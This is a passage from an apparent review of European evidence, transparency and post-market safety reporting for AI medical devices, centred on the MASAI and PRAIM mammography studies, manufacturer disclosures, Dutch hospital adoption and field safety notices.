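The strongest evidence for CE-marked AI comes from two mammography studies published too late for the 2023 review. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

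*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 women with AI and 93 without, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

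The trial aimed to show that AI did not raise this rate by more than 20%. It succeeded narrowly. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them. Screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis found 29% more cancers at screening and 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper. Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the trial. It did not report on deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to measure.

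PRAIM, the German study, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use Vara's software. The software tagged examinations that looked clearly normal, and it alerted radiologists if they had judged an examination normal but it rated the examination highly suspicious. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the software.

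| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled for more tests, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment makes a large difference, especially to the recall rate. It was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing their software. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to another program for the rest, so the AI group contained too many easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during data collection and changed their analysis plan to give each examination a weight based on who read it and how the AI had tagged it. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but weighting, unlike randomisation, cannot rule out unknown differences between the groups.

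More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive, so some women may have had treatment they did not need. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant, and the study did not yet have data on interval cancers. Some authors worked for Vara.

The researchers also simulated screening in which no radiologist read the 57% of examinations that the AI tagged as normal, which is close to the use that Vara's newest certificate covers. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, but the study did not test this in practice.

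### How far these results extend

MASAI and PRAIM each tested one product in a programme where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Their results are weak evidence about the other breast products on the register, and weaker evidence about software for other organs. Breast screening is also unusually easy to study, because programmes take standard images of large numbers of women and record who turns out to have cancer. Outside radiology, AI for colonoscopy has also been tested in randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the fields with the strongest evidence of benefit.

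A new version of the same product may behave differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. The two versions showed no real difference for interval cancers. The newer version may well be better, but a clinic that installs it cannot assume the same workload or cancer detection rate as in MASAI.

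Moving software to new sites can also change its results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a Google system that did well on 115,973 stored mammograms from the British health service. When researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset the threshold at which it flags a mammogram.

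### Evidence that manufacturers do not publish

A product without a published paper may still have been tested, because its technical file may contain studies that the manufacturer has kept private. Ong and colleagues make this point about the seven eye devices for which they found no publications, and Matthews and colleagues note that manufacturers do not have to publish even a summary of the evidence behind a CE mark for pathology software. The reviews therefore measure only public evidence, and the total must be larger.

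However, no outside body checked the private evidence for many of these products before they went on sale. This was true of the class I devices (about a third of the 2020 radiology count and 10 of the 35 eye devices with EU approval) and the 24 self-certified pathology products.

Where a notified body did review the file, the evidence was probably mostly about accuracy. Tests on stored images can be enough for approval, and a company that had paid for a trial showing better patient outcomes would have a strong commercial reason to publish it. Ong and colleagues found that several eye devices had gained MDR approval based on retrospective data. Summaries published by the FDA show that all three eye devices with FDA authorisation had been through prospective trials at several centres.

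### The American comparison

Many American devices also lack strong evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 to a registered clinical trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Only three (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was a measure such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

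These figures are not comparable with the 66% of European radiology products that had a paper. Abulibdeh and colleagues mainly looked for trial registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, and did not search systematically for unregistered published studies. Their trial search would find MASAI, for instance, only if the FDA's summary for Transpara cited it. The scanners and repeat authorisations on the FDA's list also lower the percentage. More than three devices probably have outcome data, but the number would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

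*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023. Information on how the manufacturer had collected its data was available for 305 of them, and 49 of those (16%) had purely prospective data. This is about the same as the share of prospective studies among the newer European radiology papers. Six of the 691 devices had a randomised trial.

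## What manufacturers disclose and what hospitals use

Before buying an AI device, a hospital can read the manufacturer's website, any published papers, the product's register entry and, since 2026, usually a EUDAMED entry. These sources often leave out where the training data came from and which patients the software suits.

### Public documentation for 14 radiology products

In a paper published in 2024, the researchers who had looked up 14 class IIb radiology products in EUDAMED in January 2023 also scored what the manufacturers had made public about them. They spent up to ten minutes on each manufacturer's website, then read the register entry, any EUDAMED entry, and open-access papers with at least one author from the manufacturer. One researcher answered 55 questions about each product, giving 1 point if the information was fully available, 0.5 if partly available and 0 if missing.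 The questions included where the manufacturer had collected its training data, whether accuracy differed between demographic groups, and which settings the product had not yet been tested in.

Vara's mammography software scored highest, with 33.5 out of 55 points (60.9%). The percentages reported for each group of questions imply the following breakdown.

| Subject | Questions | Vara's points |
|---|---|---|
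| Intended use | 4 | 4 |
| Development of the algorithm | 16 | 13.5 |
| Ethics | 20 | 6.5 |
| Validation and limits on deployment | 15 | 9.5 |

The median score was 29.1%, and the lowest was 6.4%, for SenseCare Lung Pro, a Chinese product for finding nodules and pneumonia on CT scans. Every product did badly on the 20 ethics questions, which make up more than a third of the total. Without them, Vara would have scored 77%.

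Manufacturers had published nothing about the training data for seven of the 14 products. They named the makes of scanner that produced the data for only two. For four products, they reported that patients had consented to the use of their data or that an ethics board had waived consent. No manufacturer explained how it monitored its software for bias after sale. Only Oxipit, whose software picks out normal chest X-rays, discussed the harm that a wrong result could cause, and it considered that harm negligible.

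Half of the products came with some warning about where they might not work. The maker of CAD4TB, for example, ruled out use in the youngest children, and ScreenPoint wrote that its mostly Western training data might explain why Transpara had performed less well in an Asian setting. No manufacturer covered all three of patient groups, clinical settings and scanner models.

Only four of the 14 products had a EUDAMED entry at the time, and those entries contained little to help a buyer. None described how the company had designed or tested the software, and the database had no fields for algorithms or training data. Only the entry for SenseCare Chest DR Pro included a warning not to rely on the software alone for a diagnosis.

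A high score means that a company has published a lot about its product, which may still perform badly. The researchers did not check whether the information was correct, and a company that reported poor accuracy in full would earn full points. The scores also depended heavily on whether the company had published a paper. The four products without one scored between 6.4% and 11.8%, and the other ten between 22.7% and 60.9%. Papers with no author from the company did not count, so the independent studies that a hospital might trust most did not raise a product's score. Hospitals may also be able to get unpublished documents from vendors.

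### Intended use statements

The manufacturers of 11 of the 14 products stated clearly what the software takes in and what it produces. Intended use statements should contain more than that, but a larger study found that few do. In 2022, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues asked the makers of all products on the Health AI Register for their statements (*How AI should be used in radiology*, 2024). The makers of 46 products did not reply. After removing duplicates and discontinued products, the researchers had 139 statements.

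The MDR's definition of intended purpose does not list what a statement must contain, so the researchers took six items from international standards for medical devices. The table gives the share of statements that included each item.

| Item | All (139) | Certified under the old directive (107) | Certified under the MDR (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the body | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| How the software works and how to use its output | 83% | 87% | 72% |
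| Medical condition | 64% | 67% | 53% |
| Intended user | 58% | 54% | 72% |
| Patient population | 21% | 18% | 31% |
| Setting, such as screening or emergency care | 17% | 17% | 19% |

Only seven of the 139 statements included all six items. Of the 132 incomplete statements, 22 lacked only one item, but 78 contained three or fewer. All 32 products certified under the MDR were in class IIa or IIb, so a notified body had assessed their makers. Their statements named the user and the patients more often than the older statements did, but named the medical condition less often. These differences are uncertain because they rest on only 32 products, but outside review clearly had not ensured that the statements were complete.

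One statement, with the company's name removed, reads "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". A hospital cannot tell from this whether the software is for chests or wrists, or for adults or children. If the manufacturer had tested it only on chest X-rays of adults, a department that used it on children would not have the clinical evidence that supported the CE mark, and staff could not learn this from the statement. The same problem arises when a department examines patients with symptoms using software designed for screening healthy people, because patients with symptoms are more likely to be ill and may have different diseases.

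The researchers also found disclaimers in 56 statements and judged that 13 of them contradicted what the product claimed to do. One chest X-ray tool lists suspected findings and marks where they are, but its statement says it is "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device". Taken literally, that would leave a radiologist little use for the tool. Some of the other conflicts are more debatable. In seven statements, manufacturers told users to follow the standard of care while claiming that the product helps with diagnosis, triage or risk scoring. For triage products, the instruction and the claim may be compatible, because software can reorder a radiologist's queue without changing how the radiologist reads each image.

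The vendors supplied these statements for a public website, and their instructions for use may contain some of the missing details. But the vendors that did not reply may well disclose less than those that did. Van Leeuwen and colleagues have put statements on the register with the vendors' permission, so hospitals can compare them with a sales presentation.

### Use in Dutch radiology departments

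Many products with a CE mark have few users. For *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands*, Van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues (2023) sent a questionnaire to Dutch hospitals each spring from 2020 to 2022. They had a contact, usually a radiologist, at 54 of the country's 69 hospital organisations. They counted only products that were on the register in July 2022. An implementation is one product in use at one organisation.

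| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that replied | 43 | 36 | 33 |
| Radiology departments using AI | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| Share of those that replied | 33% | 53% | 70% |
| Share of all 69 organisations | 20% | 28% | 33% |
| Implementations | 19 | 38 | 68 |
| Different products in use | 7 | 18 | 34 |

The rise from 33% to 70% exaggerates the growth, because departments without AI were more likely to stop replying after the first year. The share of all 69 organisations is safer, but it is a minimum because it counts departments that did not reply as non-users. Use certainly grew, since the number of users rose even as the number of replies fell. Departments that already had AI also added more, going from one or two products each in 2020 to an average of three in 2022.

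Large hospitals were more likely to report using AI. In 2022, 18 of the 32 academic and teaching organisations said they used it, compared with 5 of the 37 general hospitals, although only 11 general hospitals replied. AI was most often used for chest CT, mainly to look for lung nodules, and brain CT, mainly for stroke, with 17 implementations each. X-rays of bones and joints followed with 12.

The 34 products in use were 17% of the 202 on the register. Dutch companies supplied about a quarter of the implementations, which suggests that having a local supplier helps adoption and that the mix of products may differ elsewhere in Europe.

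In 2022, respondents mentioned cost most often as an obstacle (15), followed by the difficulty of connecting the software to hospital IT systems (14). Nine mentioned a lack of validation, up from six in 2020, while mentions of legal problems fell from six to three. Thirteen respondents had a budget for AI in the coming year, the same number as in 2021. Six departments had stopped using a total of seven products because they lacked money or the results were disappointing.

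Among departments that used AI, 28% of respondents thought it had improved patients' health, another 32% thought it had both improved health and saved money, and none reported savings alone. A third said the value was unclear. These were mostly personal impressions, often from the people who had led the projects. If the benefit is mainly better health, a radiology department may struggle to justify the purchase, because it pays for the software and any savings may appear in another department's budget. Payment rules can make the purchase easier to justify. Mammography was the most common use in an American survey from 2020, and van Leeuwen and colleagues think this is probably because the American system had paid for computer-aided reading of mammograms for two decades.

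The Dutch figures are more than four years old and may not reflect current use. Use in Europe has probably increased since then because Germany now requires computer-assisted detection in lung screening and large breast screening studies have reported their results. These developments don't make the software cheaper or easier to install, but platforms that run products from many vendors could reduce the work of integration. Four Dutch organisations already used such a platform in 2022.

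### Reporting harm after sale

Once a hospital uses a device, the MDR requires the manufacturer to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) applies these duties to software as a medical device (SaMD) that clears some prostate MRI scans without a radiologist. The manufacturer has two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. It must also report any significant rise in minor incidents.

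Suppose a hospital finds prostate cancer in several men whose scans the software had cleared. Staff should keep the scans and the software's outputs and tell the manufacturer, which must report the cases and investigate. If the investigation shows that the software misses cancers under one scanner setting, the manufacturer has to correct the fault and send users a field safety notice explaining the problem and what to do about it. Until the correction arrives, the hospital may need radiologists to read all scans made with that setting.

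Reporting depends on someone noticing the error and connecting it to the software. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, noted that staff often fail to link harm to a device or do not know how to report it, and expected particularly few reports of indirect harm, such as a delayed diagnosis. A missed cancer may be discovered only years later, when it may look like a radiologist's mistake.

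Their article is the protocol for a systematic review of adverse events involving AI devices. The reviewers planned to search the American and Australian adverse event databases and the British regulator's field safety notices. Two reviewers would check that each report concerned a device with AI, then classify the events and compare them by country, medical specialty and type of use. The protocol includes no EU database because a preliminary search found public access to such reports only in those three countries. A 2026 article on regulatory databases by Ong, Kale and colleagues draws on the same project. It describes the review as covering the EU, Australia and the United States, but it cites only the protocol and gives no event counts. The review therefore provides no figures for Europe so far.

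European data are hard to obtain because each country keeps its own records, and the EUDAMED module for incident reports is not yet in use. National authorities mostly publish notices about corrective action, not the incident reports behind them. Germany lists corrective actions in German, France lists recalls and safety information in French, and Ireland publishes safety notices with a monthly summary. None of these lists has a label for AI, so Ong and colleagues had to screen reports by hand. They tried language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough.

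### European safety notices

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, partly solved this problem with a program that collects field safety notices from regulators' websites in 18 European countries, including Switzerland and the UK. They searched these notices for the names of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant notices, 179 notices remained, covering 39 of the 903 devices (4.3%).

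The 4.3% figure does not measure the share of European AI devices with a safety problem, because the list omits products sold only in Europe and includes many that may never have reached the European market. In the 2021 comparison, only 56% of American devices also had a CE mark, so the share with notices is probably higher among devices sold in both markets. The notices also vary in seriousness, from labelling errors to malfunctioning algorithms. Some concern scanners and other equipment whose faults may be unrelated to AI.

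Ren and colleagues combined the notices with American adverse event reports to see what had gone wrong. Software faults affected 38 devices, and 31 had use problems, meaning that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. Devices with use problems had a higher estimated risk of recall in the United States, though the estimate is very uncertain. Clearer intended use statements might prevent some of these problems, but the researchers did not examine those statements.

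The researchers also found that devices with European notices were more likely to be recalled in the United States. Of the 25 devices that appeared only in the European data, seven had been recalled (28%), compared with 22 of the 826 devices with no reports in either source (2.7%). A manufacturer that recalls a product worldwide has to notify its European customers, so the European notices may record the same events as the American recalls and don't necessarily give early warning of them.

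American figures on harm are more detailed. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events for 36 of its 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 article on the safety of AI in healthcare, such reports show that AI devices can be involved in harm but do not give a reliable estimate of how often. A reliable estimate would require knowing how many events went unreported and how many patients each device had examined. In Europe, manufacturers of devices in class IIa and above must include usage estimates in their periodic safety reports, which go to notified bodies and authorities but not to the public.
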